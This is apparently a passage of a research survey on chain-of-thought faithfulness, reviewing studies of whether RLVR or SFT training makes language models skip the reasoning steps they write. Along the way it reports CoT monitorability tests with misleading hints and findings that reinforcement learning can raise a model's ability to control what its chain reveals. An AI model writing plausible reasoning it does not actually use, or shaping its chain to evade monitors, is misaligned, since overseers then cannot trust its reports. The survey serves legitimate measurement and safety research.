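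People who hold this view tend to regard SFT as safer because it trains the model on every token of the chain as well as on the answer. *RFEval* contrasts SFT, which directly rewards a coherent chain and answer, with RLVR, which mostly rewards the right format and a correct result. But a model can write a coherent chain without using it, as Wang and colleagues pointed out about training on flawless examples.

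### Planting errors in a model's own reasoning

The broadest evidence for the view comes from *RFEval*. Its problems cover seven tasks: writing code, mathematics, formal logic, checking claims against scientific tables, answering questions about medical abstracts, legal questions, and deciding whether a paper deserves acceptance. For each problem, OpenAI's o3 wrote a plausible but flawed line of reasoning that leads to a particular wrong answer. GPT-5 screened these texts and rejected 1,313 of the 8,499. The researchers then put each remaining text after the marker that opens the tested model's thinking, so that the model would continue it as its own.

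One problem is to find the number of diagonals in a regular octagon. A polygon with n sides has n(n − 3)/2 diagonals, so the correct answer is 20. The planted reasoning instead has the formula n(n − 4)/2, based on the claim that the count includes each side twice, and ends just before the calculation that would give 16.

A judge model, again o3, reads each part of the output and records its stance, meaning the answer that this part supports. The parts are the planted reasoning, the model's continuation, any explanation it adds, and the final answer. The benchmark has two criteria:

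- Stance consistency: each part supports the same answer as the part before it, or explicitly identifies the error that made the model change its mind.
- Causal influence: with the flawed text planted, the model's reasoning or its final answer takes a different stance from the one it took without the text.

An output counts as faithful only if the model is consistent both with and without the planted text, and the text had a causal influence. The researchers exclude cases where the planted text agrees with the model's original reasoning, because no change would be expected.

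Suppose a model answers 20 to the octagon question when no formula is planted. If it follows the planted formula and answers 16, it counts as faithful, although it is wrong. If it accepts the formula but answers 20 without comment, it has made a silent correction and fails on consistency. A model that openly corrects the planted error and returns to 20 also fails under the published scoring formula, because its reasoning and answer are both the same as before.

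Across twelve open-weight models, 49.7 percent of outputs were unfaithful. The share of faithful outputs ranged from 73.3 percent for Qwen3-32B to 26.1 percent for Magistral-Small, a model from the French company Mistral. Neither size nor accuracy predicted faithfulness well. Of OpenAI's two open models, the one with 120 billion parameters scored 27.5 percent and the one with 20 billion scored 32.1 percent. After the researchers allowed for differences between models and tasks, the correlation between accuracy and faithfulness was 0.09, too small to distinguish from zero.

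Scores were lowest in code (24.2 percent) and mathematics (28.1 percent), and highest on legal questions (70.2 percent). This seems to support the outcome-reward view, since developers use RLVR most often for code and mathematics. The researchers suggest another explanation, which is that a model must fix an error in a calculation to finish it properly, and often does so without saying so, whereas a legal argument can lead to several defensible conclusions.

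Their own breakdown of the failures only partly supports this explanation. In code and mathematics, 51 and 54 percent of the failures, respectively, were failures of causal influence, meaning the planted text didn't change the model's stance. Inconsistency after the planted text, the category that includes silent corrections, accounted for 29 and 38 percent. The planted errors also seem to have been weaker in these two subjects, which may explain some of the low scores. Human reviewers gave two verdicts on each of about ten samples per task. They approved the planted text in 13 of 20 verdicts for code and 15 of 20 for mathematics, but in 98 of 100 for the other five tasks.

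#### The same model with different training

Models from different developers differ in many ways besides their use of RLVR, so the researchers compared versions of the same model from different stages of training. They used two models, MiMo-7B from the Chinese company Xiaomi and Olmo-3-7B from the Allen Institute for AI. The table gives the percentage of faithful outputs.

| Training after the base model | MiMo-7B | Olmo-3-7B |
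|---|---|---|
| None | 59.3 | 65.9 |
| SFT only | 60.1 | 61.4 |
| RLVR only | 58.7 | no result |
| SFT, then RLVR | 46.3 | 50.9 |

Adding RLVR after SFT lowered the score by about 14 points in MiMo and 10 in Olmo. These comparisons are better evidence than any ranking of different models, because the architecture and original training text stay roughly the same within each family, and the drop appears in two families from unrelated developers.

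However, RLVR alone barely lowered MiMo's score, from 59.3 to 58.7 percent. If outcome rewards alone taught skipping, the drop should have been larger. Either the combination with SFT matters, or the two RLVR runs differed in some other way. The scores also come from different sets of problems. The planted text contradicted the model's original stance on 54 percent of problems for the RLVR-only model and 72 percent for the model trained with SFT and then RLVR.

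The gap between these two versions of MiMo also varies widely by subject. In mathematics, the RLVR-only version was faithful in 33.5 percent of cases and the version with both stages in 7.1 percent. On the medical abstracts, the figures were 69.6 and 41.6 percent. On legal questions, the version with both stages was more faithful, at 85.8 percent compared with 77.9 percent for RLVR alone. Failures of causal influence made up 69 percent of all failures in the version with both stages, so in most of its failures its stance did not change. This could mean that the model ignores its written reasoning or that it has become good at catching errors.

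The researchers also tested whether a reward for the reasoning text would be lower for outputs with an inconsistent stance. They applied one from Open-R1, an open reproduction of DeepSeek's training, to outputs from four R1-Distill models. Consistent outputs averaged 0.63 and inconsistent ones 0.67. A reward can therefore score the steps without measuring whether they lead to the answer. This comparison doesn't show what caused the inconsistency, since DeepSeek didn't use reinforcement learning to train the R1-Distill models.

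*RFEval* treats all of a model's reasoning as one block, so it can't identify which steps a model skips. In a pilot version that checked each step against the one before it, Qwen3-32B's score fell from 73.3 to 47.2 percent, and R1-Distill-Llama-8B's fell from 58.5 to 30.7 percent. Some of this decline is automatic, because a chain with more checks has more chances to fail one.

### Measuring dependence before and after RLVR

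Yu and colleagues tested the view more directly by running RLVR and measuring the same model before and after. They started from Qwen2.5-3B, a small instruction-following model that can write out its working but had not yet been trained as a reasoning model. They trained it on each of 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of puzzles with automatic answer checks. The tasks include geometry, fractions, small sudokus, word sorting and the Tower of Hanoi. Each training run used GRPO on 20,000 examples and allowed up to 1,024 tokens of reasoning. They picked tasks on which the model initially scored neither very low nor close to perfect, so that it had something to learn.

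#### Two measures

Their first measure, Causal Importance of Reasoning (CIR), is a refined version of cutting the chain short. Take a chain of T tokens. Let p_k be the probability that the model gives to its final answer if it has to answer after the first k tokens, and p_T the probability after the whole chain. Then

CIR = (1/T) Σ JS(p_k, p_T), summed over k from 1 to T.

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. Here each distribution has only two outcomes, that the model gives this answer or that it doesn't. If H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p) is the uncertainty of such a distribution and m is the average of p and q, then

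JS(p, q) = H(m) − ½[H(p) + H(q)].

This is 0 when the two probabilities are equal and at most ln 2, or about 0.69.

Suppose a chain has four tokens and the probability of the final answer after each one is 0.1, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. The divergences from the last value are 0.368, 0.368, 0.102 and 0, and their average is 0.21. If the probability is already 0.9 at the start of the chain and stays there after every token, all the divergences are 0, and so is CIR.

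A chain can be useful and still have a low CIR. Suppose a chain has ten tokens, and the probability is 0.1 after the first and 0.9 after each of the other nine. Its CIR is only 0.04, even though the model may have worked out the answer in the second token and spent the rest checking it. CIR averages over the whole chain, so long checks lower it. Values very close to zero are harder to explain this way.

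For the second measure, Sufficiency of Reasoning (SR), the researchers delete the final answer wherever it appears in the chain and give the rest to another model, GPT-4o-mini, with instructions to follow the reasoning to an answer. GPT-4o-mini does this once with the original question and once without it. SR is 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they don't. A chain that scores 0 is too vague or incomplete to use without the question. SR measures whether someone else could use the chain, so a fall in SR is not in itself evidence of skipping.

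#### What changed during training

CIR fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and SR on 17. At the end of training, CIR was below 0.1 on 18 tasks. Yu and colleagues claim that RLVR does not reliably improve either measure, and their results support that well. The results don't support the stronger claim that RLVR usually makes a model depend less on its chain, because CIR didn't fall on the other 21 tasks.

Part of the problem existed before training. Tasks that scored low at the start tended to score low at the end, with a rank correlation of 0.40 for CIR and 0.62 for SR. On those tasks, the outcome reward failed to correct the problem.

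Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. Where it improved by less, SR fell on 63 percent of tasks. When the researchers ran the same training on the hardest problems in MATH, accuracy rose from 11 to 56 percent, CIR from 0.23 to 0.51, and SR from 0.23 to 0.42. This fits the idea that an outcome reward favors the more accurate route. If a model can't get the answer directly, chains that help it reach the answer earn more reward than chains that don't, and training strengthens them. The gains on MATH are somewhat at odds with *RFEval*, where mathematics had some of the lowest scores.

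#### Training without a chain

To test whether the chains contributed anything, Yu and colleagues trained the model again on the same tasks and with the same settings, except for a prompt that forced it to answer immediately. On tasks where both CIR and SR had ended below 0.15, the model that reasoned first finished about 5 points less accurate, on average, than the model that answered immediately. On the remaining tasks, it finished 18 points more accurate.

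This control is the best evidence in the study that a model can earn an outcome reward without using its chain. On the first group of tasks, the model learned as much without a chain, so the chain can't have caused its improvement. The result also makes the two measures more credible, because they picked out the tasks on which reasoning didn't help.

Both measures rose when the researchers fine-tuned the model on a few worked examples before RLVR, or added a reward for high CIR or SR. The model could write better chains, but the outcome reward alone hadn't trained it to, so the earlier results don't simply mean that these tasks need no written reasoning.

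#### What an idle chain looks like

In one task, the model has to apply a list of operations to a small grid of numbers, such as deleting a column, replacing one digit with another, or mirroring the grid. The model trained with RLVR writes that it will work step by step, then describes each operation in turn, for example "removing the 3rd column and replacing all 8s with 6s". It never writes down the grid after any of these operations, so the chain doesn't show how it got the finished grid in its answer. In geometry, by contrast, RLVR tended to produce chains with slopes, equations of lines and a calculated point of intersection, and CIR rose.

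Other chains shrank even further. On a four-by-four sudoku, the trained model restated the rules and wrote that it would use them to fill in the missing numbers. Llama-3.2-3B, trained on the same tasks, ended up writing only "reasoning process here" for futoshiki, a number puzzle with inequality signs. That phrase is the prompt's placeholder for the model's reasoning. We would expect chains like these if the reward had stopped depending on them.

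The most striking cases in this study are not very good examples of skipping, though. A chain that lists operations without their results contains few claims about how the model reached its answer, and a reader can easily see that the work is missing. Writing such a chain is closer to openly leaving out the steps than to writing 18 − 19 and then ignoring it. These cases show that RLVR can leave a model with a chain that doesn't affect its answer, but they don't show RLVR producing detailed derivations that the model doesn't use.

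A Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters ended with low scores on most tasks. With 7 billion parameters, SR generally improved during training, although CIR still ended near zero on some tasks. The researchers also tried a modified version of GRPO on five tasks and got very similar chains, so the effect doesn't seem to be specific to one algorithm. But all of these models are small, and each run covered a single kind of puzzle. Frontier developers train much larger models on many kinds of problems together, and a habit of using the chain on hard problems might carry over to easier ones.

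### Evidence from models that look at images

Zhao, Shah and colleagues found a similar pattern in vision-language models, which take images as well as text, in *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026). They trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO on questions about counting and spatial relations. During training, a judge model compared each chain's conclusion with the answer. Accuracy rose, but chains and answers generally agreed less often as training went on. The size of the effect is uncertain, because changing the random seed sometimes changed the results more than changing the training data did. The test also checks only whether the chain and answer agree, so it misses any skipped step that happens to point to the right answer.

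Li and colleagues trained Qwen models to rate the quality of photographs, with a reward that depended only on how well the ratings matched human ones. Then they replaced a model's chain about one photograph with a chain it had written about another, and had it rate the first photograph. They measured agreement with human ratings by rank correlation, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

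Before RLVR, the swap reduced the seven-billion-parameter model's correlation from 0.60 to 0.05, so the model was mostly rating the photograph described in the text. After RLVR, the swap reduced it only from 0.89 to 0.81. RLVR had a smaller effect on a model with 32 billion parameters; after training, the swap still reduced its correlation from 0.82 to 0.39. A direct route to the answer is easier to learn here than in mathematics, because the model can see the image the whole time and rating it doesn't require a derivation. The untrained model didn't need its own chain either, since its correlation rose slightly when the researchers replaced the chain with meaningless filler.

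The chains had become much more informative. When Li and colleagues gave the untrained seven-billion-parameter model the trained model's chains for the same photographs, its correlation rose from 0.60 to 0.88. RLVR had improved the model's written reasoning while making the model rely on it less.

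## The view that reinforcement learning makes models use their reasoning

An outcome reward depends only on the final answer, but training with it can still change the written steps. If a model needs good steps to reach right answers, most rewarded solutions will have good steps, and training will make such solutions more common. Several studies also find that models trained with reinforcement learning depend on their written steps more than other models do.

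### How the reward can favor sound steps

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, turn this idea into a theorem about GRPO. They call a chain correct if it gives the accurate and necessary logic leading to the right answer. For a given question, p is the probability that the model writes a correct chain, α is the probability of a right answer after a correct chain, and β is the probability of a right answer after an incorrect one. Their main assumption is that α is greater than β, which they believe holds because ordinary pre-training gives a model enough knowledge and logic.

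GRPO compares each solution's reward with the average for its group, which is pα + (1 − p)β if the group is large. If σ is the standard deviation of the rewards, the expected advantages are:

- Correct chain: (1 − p)(α − β) / σ
- Incorrect chain: −p(α − β) / σ

When α is greater than β, the first is positive and the second is negative. Training therefore makes correct chains more likely, although the reward does not directly measure their correctness.

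Suppose the model writes a correct chain 30 percent of the time, and that correct chains lead to the right answer 90 percent of the time (α = 0.9) and incorrect chains 20 percent of the time (β = 0.2). The average reward is 0.41 and the standard deviation is about 0.49, so a correct chain has an expected advantage of about 1.00 and an incorrect one about −0.43. An incorrect chain that happens to end in the right answer gets the same advantage as any other right answer, about 1.20, but only a fifth of incorrect chains do.

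The assumption also implies that the model uses its chain in some way. Two attempts at the same question differ only in the text the model has written so far. If correct chains lead to right answers more often than incorrect chains do, the answer must depend on that text. It needn't depend on every step, though, because a model could ignore the intermediate lines and copy its answer from the last one.

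### Counting only sound solutions

Wen and colleagues were responding to a common criticism of RLVR, that it only helps a model find solutions it could already write. Critics point to Pass@K, the probability that at least one of K attempts at a question is right. RLVR usually raises Pass@1, but as K grows, the base model often catches up.

Wen and colleagues reply that a base model given hundreds of attempts can get some answers right by luck. One AIME 2024 problem concerns a rhombus whose corners lie on a hyperbola and whose diagonals cross at the origin. The base model Qwen2.5-32B assumed that the rhombus was a square, placed the crossing point away from the origin, and still got the correct answer, 480.

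They therefore introduced CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt only if both the answer and the chain are correct. If a model makes G attempts, of which C have a right answer and D have a right answer and a correct chain, then

Pass@K = 1 − (G−C choose K) / (G choose K)

CoT-Pass@K = 1 − (G−D choose K) / (G choose K).

With ten attempts, four right answers and one right answer backed by a correct chain, Pass@2 is 0.67 and CoT-Pass@2 is 0.20.

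Wen and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, the same model after RLVR on about 17,000 mathematics problems. An eight-billion-parameter DeepSeek model judged each chain three times. The researchers reported results for chains that passed at least once, at least twice, and all three times, and they checked some of the hardest cases by hand.

On the AIME problems from 2024 and 2025, the base model caught up with the RLVR-trained model on Pass@K but stayed well behind on CoT-Pass@K, even with 1,024 attempts. The gap was widest on the 2025 problems, which appeared after the base model's training data ended. The difference was small on two easier sets of mathematics problems, and RLVR brought no improvement on Minerva, which includes many physics questions.

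Wen and colleagues also fine-tuned the base model on chains from different stages of RLVR. Chains from later stages produced better models, and fine-tuning on the final model's chains nearly reproduced that model's accuracy on single attempts. This is good evidence that RLVR improved the written reasoning, but weaker evidence about whether models skip the steps they write, because Li and colleagues' photograph-rating model wrote better chains after RLVR while relying on them less.

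### When correct steps stop mattering

The theorem depends on the gap between α and β. If the model answers just as accurately after an incorrect chain as after a correct one, both expected advantages are zero, and the reward no longer favors correct chains.

In the modulo 97 problem, α and β are both 1 for a model that works from the question. For a model that works from the written step, α is close to 1 and β is close to 0, and the reward strongly favors writing 18. So the theorem explains how an outcome reward can improve the steps of a model that already uses them, but not why a model that skips steps would begin to use them.

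According to Yu and colleagues, they got their results because their model could solve many of the puzzles without a chain of thought, so RLVR could raise its accuracy without shaping what it wrote.

Wen and colleagues expect the gap to widen during training, as sound reasoning becomes more reliable and lucky guesses become rarer. But the outcome reward also reinforces every right answer that follows a wrong step, which pushes β up. Their training run suggests this can happen. After 400 steps, the model almost always gave the right answer to most of the training questions they call fully optimized. But for the median question, only about 70 percent of the right answers came with a correct chain. On those questions, flawed chains led to right answers nearly as often as correct chains did.

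Some of the chains may have been sound, since the judge makes mistakes. If many were flawed, more training of the same kind would not fix them, because when every solution in a group reaches the right answer, every advantage is zero. Wen and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and also that RLVR can reinforce a false belief from pre-training if it happens to produce right answers.

The gap may be harder to maintain in stronger models. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) found that models with better pre-training, measured by how well they predict text, can solve more problems without writing a chain. Very weak models, on the other hand, can fail to reason even after RLVR. *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed* (2025) trained models to calculate probabilities in networks of causes and effects.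 RLVR reduced derivation and calculation errors in models that could already reason fairly well, but models with three billion parameters failed to reason both before and after it.

### Scrambling the written steps

*Correlation or Causation* (Fu, Bao and colleagues, 2025) tests more directly whether models use their reasoning. Many reasoning models write a long draft, then a shorter worked solution, then the answer. Fu and colleagues replaced the draft or the worked solution with random reasoning and kept the rest fixed. Separately, they added a false suggestion to the question, such as "I think the answer is" followed by a wrong answer. They tested each model on six sets of arithmetic, mathematics and logic problems, and checked whether each change affected accuracy by a statistically significant amount.

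Fu and colleagues call the result a causal chain if the written reasoning affects the answer and a false suggestion doesn't. QwQ-32B, which they describe as trained almost entirely with RLVR, showed this pattern on five of the six tasks, as did DeepSeek-R1. Three R1-Distill models showed it on three tasks each, as did Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which is not a reasoning model. They also trained three-billion-parameter Qwen models with GRPO and report that this pattern grew stronger during training.

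Even with this pattern, a model may not have used its steps on every problem. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, random steps in the worked solution lowered R1's accuracy significantly, from 96.2 to 85.8 percent. R1 still answered most problems correctly, and it could have taken those answers from its draft, which was still there. Random text in the draft had no significant effect on R1 in any of the six tasks, but in that test the worked solution was still there. Because each test leaves one usable copy of the reasoning in place, the tests probably understate how much R1 depends on its text as a whole. They also don't identify which steps in a long draft mattered.

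### Monitorability during training

Other evidence concerns monitorability, or how well someone reading the chain can detect what influenced the answer. Anthropic had already found that faithfulness on hint tests rose early in reinforcement learning and then levelled off. The reward doesn't target such gains, and *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju, 2026) examined when they appear.

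Xiong and colleagues ran GRPO for 800 steps on two small models that could already write long chains of reasoning, R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and Qwen3-4B. The reward depended on the result and, with a tenth of the weight, on the format. The training data covered mathematics, code, science and instruction following, where the response must meet conditions a program can check, such as a word limit. They trained separate models on each kind of data, on all four together, and on everything except instruction following.

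#### How they measured it

The measure comes from Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, an OpenAI paper. In the main version, the experimenters add a hint that points to a wrong answer. The hint may be a remark attributed to a Stanford professor, a piece of grading code, or an answer obtained by breaking into a system. Another language model, the monitor, reads the output and judges whether the hint influenced the answer. The score is

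sensitivity × √(specificity without a hint × specificity when the model rejects the hint).

Sensitivity is the share of influenced answers that the monitor flags, and specificity is the share of uninfluenced answers that it does not flag. Suppose a model gives the hinted answer 60 percent of the time with the hint and 15 percent without it. The hint then accounts for three quarters of the hinted answers given with the hint. If the monitor flags 45 percent of all those hinted answers, its sensitivity is 0.45 / 0.75, or 0.60. If both specificities are 0.90, the score is 0.54.

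#### What raised it

The table gives average changes in this score for the two models on science, code and general-knowledge questions. The first column of numbers shows the change from the starting model to the best result in the first 300 steps, and the second shows the change from that early peak to later results.

| Training data | Steps 0–300 | Steps 300–800 |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | +0.17 | +0.03 |
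| All four kinds | +0.15 | +0.09 |
| All except instruction following | +0.12 | +0.05 |
| Code | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Mathematics | +0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | +0.06 | 0.00 |

Most of the gain came early, although picking the best checkpoint from a noisy series somewhat exaggerates its size. The gain also depended heavily on the kind of training data. Training Qwen3-4B on science made its chains of thought slightly less monitorable on science questions. Adding 600 steps of instruction-following training after 600 steps on the other three kinds of data raised the peak score from 0.54 to 0.64 for Qwen3-4B and from 0.42 to 0.57 for the smaller model.

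Xiong and colleagues varied the response limit and problem difficulty in the smaller model's mathematics training. When they raised the limit from 4,096 to 8,192 tokens, the average score fell from 0.36 to 0.29. The score was 0.39 after training on easy problems and 0.21 after training on hard ones. They attribute this difference to how rarely the model earned a reward on hard problems. Monitorability did not consistently rise with accuracy. Instruction-following training made the smaller model's chains more monitorable but considerably reduced its performance on other tasks.

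#### What happened inside the models

RLVR tends to make a model's output more predictable, and the more predictable versions were usually more monitorable too. Xiong and colleagues suggest that the model settles on a narrower set of reasoning patterns, which are easier to follow.

Xiong and colleagues also measured attention, the weights that determine how much each token draws on earlier ones. In more monitorable versions of the model, both the chain and the answer gave more attention to the question, while the answer tended to give less attention to the chain. Xiong and colleagues say the gains did not come from the model relying more on its reasoning, since we would then expect the answer to give more attention to the chain. They warn that a model could score well by staying close to the prompt while its chain remains a plausible justification. Attention is only a rough guide, because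 a token can receive little attention and still determine the answer.

In another test, they changed the conclusion at the end of a draft and checked whether the final answer changed with it. For Qwen3-4B, versions that followed the changed conclusion more often also tended to be more monitorable. The relationship was less consistent for the smaller model. This test is more relevant to whether models skip steps, but a model could pass it by copying the draft's last line without using any of the earlier steps.

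The hint scores are also noisy, because Xiong and colleagues sampled only four responses to each hinted question. Guan and colleagues later added a filter to make such estimates less sensitive to questions dominated by noise (*Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, 2026).

Pachocki and colleagues, at a frontier developer, found that reinforcement learning can also increase a model's ability to control what its chain shows. They take this, together with models' growing ability to solve problems without a chain, as a sign that models will become harder to monitor. The early rise in small models shows that RLVR can make a model's chain reveal more about outside influences, but it is little evidence of whether the model uses the steps it writes.

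### Deleting one sentence at a time

*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* claims the largest difference between kinds of training. Abhinaba Basu and Pavan Chakraborty asked 16 models to think step by step on up to six tasks, including grade-school mathematics, medical questions and judging whether a film review is positive. They treated each sentence of a response as a step. Then they gave the model the same question with all but one of the steps, and again with only one step.

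- Necessity is the share of steps whose removal changes the answer.
- Sufficiency is the share of steps that lead to the original answer on their own.
- The combined score is necessity × (1 − sufficiency).

Suppose a response has six steps. Removing either of two steps changes the answer, and one step is enough by itself to produce the original answer. Necessity is 2/6, sufficiency is 1/6, and the combined score is 2/6 × (1 − 1/6), or 0.28. A step that is enough by itself lowers this score, whereas Zhao and colleagues' True Thinking Score counts it as evidence that the model uses the step.

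The table gives percentages for some of the models.

| Model | Necessity, reviews | Sufficiency, reviews | Necessity, mathematics | Sufficiency, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o4-mini | 88.3 | 1.6 | 87.5 | 1.7 |
| "DeepSeek-R1" 32B | 39.8 | 44.3 | 91.3 | 5.7 |
| "DeepSeek-R1" 70B | 35.6 | 40.0 | 92.5 | 6.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.1 | 98.2 | 8.8 | 80.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14.8 | 91.4 | 4.8 | 88.7 |
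| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 10.8 | 96.7 | 3.6 | 93.4 |
| Grok-4, reasoning | 1.4 | 96.8 | 15.7 | 83.1 |
| Grok-4, non-reasoning | 7.2 | 89.7 | 6.5 | 40.1 |

The necessity of o4-mini's steps was between 74 and 88 percent on five of the six tasks, but only 24 percent on the sixth, medical questions. Most general-purpose models were below 18 percent on both tasks in the table. Basu and Chakraborty conclude that reinforcement learning matters more than size, architecture or simply having a long chain.

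This difference, if real, strongly supports the view, but Basu and Chakraborty's grouping of the models has problems. The two models labelled DeepSeek-R1 are R1-Distill models, which DeepSeek trained by SFT alone. Basu and Chakraborty list Grok-4's reasoning mode as not trained by reinforcement learning, but they note that xAI has not disclosed whether it was and that they classified it by its behavior. A low score used to classify a model can't also be evidence that models without such training score low. Developers publish only part of how they train most of the other models, and some in the general-purpose group may have had RLVR too.

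#### Can the high scores be right?

The numbers for o4-mini are hard to believe. The prompt in the sufficiency test still contains the film review, so a model that ignored the single step and read the review should nearly always give its original answer, and a model that guessed would give it half the time. But o4-mini gave its original answer only 1.6 percent of the time. Reordering the steps also changed its answer in 91 percent of cases. The most likely explanation is that many of its replies contained no answer the scoring program could read, and that the program counted these as changes.

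The mathematics results for o4-mini and the two R1-Distill models raise the same doubt. The question was still in the prompt, and these models can solve most grade-school problems without an earlier chain, so they should have repeated their original answers far more often than 2 to 7 percent of the time.

Basu and Chakraborty found one such error in their own program, which at first misread many of Claude Opus's answers on a task of sorting news stories by topic. Correcting it lowered necessity from 73 to 3.5 percent and raised accuracy from 27 to 86 percent. High necessity can therefore come from unreliable answers as well as from dependence on the steps. For example, Nemotron-Ultra had a necessity of 73 percent on medical questions but answered only 26 percent of them correctly.

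Low necessity is also ambiguous, because a chain may state its answer more than once. Two independent routes to the answer would be enough to explain GPT-5.4's necessity of 0.1 percent. Basu and Chakraborty argue that this figure would require at least 1,000 routes, which is implausible, but their formula gives an upper limit on the number of routes.

#### Three modes

Basu and Chakraborty also asked the models for answers without any reasoning, to separate those that need a chain from those that don't. They sorted 22 combinations of model and task by whether the chain raised accuracy by more than 20 percentage points and whether necessity was above 20 percent.

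- In genuine reasoning (7 cases), the chain helps and individual steps matter.
- In scaffolding (6 cases), the chain helps but the model can do without any particular step.
- In decoration (9 cases), the chain doesn't help much and individual steps rarely matter.

Individual steps never mattered when the chain didn't help. DeepSeek-V3.2 is a plausible example of scaffolding. Its chain raised accuracy on grade-school mathematics by 55 points, but removing a step changed the answer only 4 percent of the time. Writing may help the model whatever the steps contain, or its chains may repeat their results often enough that removing one sentence rarely matters.

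Basu and Chakraborty's most dramatic example is less convincing. Kimi-K2.5 scored 96 percent on mathematics with a chain of thought and 2 percent without one. It also scored only 3 percent when it judged reviews without a chain of thought, although guessing between the two options would give about 50 percent. A score so far below chance suggests that its direct replies often contained no usable answer. Basu and Chakraborty tried stricter prompts, got 0 percent, and concluded that the model can't answer without reasoning.

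A model can switch modes when the task changes. Basu and Chakraborty wrote short reviews with either a single clue or conflicting ones, such as "terrible acting but beautiful story". Claude Opus's necessity rose from 3 percent with a single clue to 35 percent with conflicting clues, and DeepSeek-V3.2's rose from 8 to 28 percent. Neither model had any further training between the two tests.

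## The view that imitation teaches skipping

SFT trains a model to reproduce finished solutions and does not reward it for reaching right answers. Some researchers suspect that SFT causes more skipping than RLVR, because a model can learn to write text that looks like reasoning while taking the answer from memory or working it out directly from the question.

### What a student learns from a worked solution

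For a question x and an example solution with tokens y₁ to y_T, SFT minimizes

loss = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁), summed over t from 1 to T.

The model predicts each token separately and can use all the text before it, including the question. The loss is therefore the same whether or not the model uses the written steps.

In imitation training, the text before each token always comes from the example, a setup called teacher forcing. The student learns to continue from the teacher's steps but gets no practice continuing from its own, which will sometimes be wrong. In RLVR, the model writes its own solutions, mistakes included, and training depends on whether they succeed.

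*A Verifiable Search Is Not a Learnable Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes how teacher forcing can teach a model to write out a check it doesn't perform. Suppose the worked solution to a puzzle tries an option, checks it against the rules and writes that it fails. The student model learns to predict this verdict like any other token. If most options in the examples fail, it can do well by writing "fails" most of the time without checking anything. The author concludes that SFT taught the model the form of an elimination step but not its logic. The model's architecture may also be part of the cause, because many of its layers compress the earlier text into a fixed-size summary, which the author argues is poorly suited to keeping track of a search.

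The training examples may also contain skipped steps. Developers often keep a solution if its final answer is right, as DeepSeek did for R1's second round of SFT. This filter can let through solutions that contain wrong steps but reach the right answer. If such a solution never corrects an error in writing, the teacher model usually either corrected it silently or didn't need the step. When a teacher can't solve a problem, developers sometimes show it the answer and ask for a chain of thought that leads there, so the student imitates reasoning that started from the answer.

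### Small networks trained on corrupted steps

Wang and colleagues tested how errors in the training text affect skipping. They started with correct chains in arithmetic modulo 97 and corrupted some of them at two rates:

- Prompt noise, ε₁, is the probability of replacing one of the two multiplied numbers in the question with a random number.
- Reasoning noise, ε₂, is the probability of replacing the first number in the written step with a random number.

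The final answer always comes from the original chain. Reasoning noise therefore produces examples such as 2 × 9 − 19 → 40 − 19 → 96, a silent correction. Prompt noise produces examples such as 5 × 9 − 19 → 18 − 19 → 96, where only the written step leads to the answer. A network that answers from the step will be right about 1 − ε₂ of the time, and one that answers from the question will be right about 1 − ε₁ of the time.

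The networks were transformers, the standard architecture for language models, but with only three layers. Wang and colleagues trained each one from scratch on two million examples. Each run took about 50 minutes on one graphics processor, so they could try many combinations of the two rates.

#### The threshold

To measure skipping, they let a network write its step, replaced the first number in that step with a random one, and checked whether the most probable answer stayed the same. The share of unchanged answers is the interventional non-flip rate (INR). The INR is 1 for a network that always skips the step and about 1 in 97, rather than 0, for one that never does, because the random number occasionally matches the original.

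They tried four levels of prompt noise between 1 and 50 percent, and varied the reasoning noise from 0.1 to 90 percent. At each level of prompt noise, the INR stayed close to 0 until the reasoning noise reached a threshold, then rose steeply. It was also close to 0 when the training data contained no errors. Those networks learned to use the written step even though ignoring it would have given an equally low loss.

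Wang and colleagues attribute this to simplicity bias, the tendency of training to find simple rules before complicated ones. Computing 18 − 19 takes one operation, while 2 × 9 − 19 takes two. If both routes are about equally accurate, the network learns the shorter one. It keeps using the step even when the question is slightly more reliable, so the threshold is slightly above the level of prompt noise.

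The researchers tested this explanation with harder questions of the form (a + b) × c − d, where the written step replaces the first two operations with their result. A network that skips the step must do three operations instead of one. As expected, it took more reasoning noise before the networks began to skip.

In another test, the expressions were reversed, so that a chain ran 18 − 19 → 2 × 9 − 19 → 96. The network still answered from 18 − 19, even though this was now the question and 2 × 9 − 19 was the written step. Simplicity bias therefore favors stepwise reasoning only when the written step makes the rest of the problem easier.

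#### From using the step to skipping it

A network can also change its method during training. With 1 percent prompt noise and 10 percent reasoning noise, Wang and colleagues observed four phases:

1. Within about 1,000 training steps, the network learned the format, such as where to put the arrows and the plus or minus sign.
2. It answered from the written step and was right about 90 percent of the time.
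3. It entered the mixed mode, in which it is confident only if the question and the step agree. Its accuracy did not improve.
4. It answered from the question and was right about 99 percent of the time.

The last change makes sense given the training data. In 9.9 percent of examples only the step is corrupted, and in 0.9 percent only the question is, so when the two conflict, the question leads to the right answer about 91 percent of the time. The network first learned the simple rule, then replaced it with a harder one that predicted the answers better.

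The training loss fell throughout, so a developer watching only loss and accuracy would have seen steady improvement while the network stopped using its steps. Wang and colleagues warn that prolonged SFT may make real models less faithful for the same reason.

Not every network went through all four phases. With prompt noise and reasoning noise both at 10 percent, the network was still in the mixed mode when training ended. With 10 percent prompt noise and 1 percent reasoning noise, it kept using the written step. The results also depended on chance. When Wang and colleagues generated new training sets with the same noise levels, the phases began at different times, and some networks ended in a different phase.

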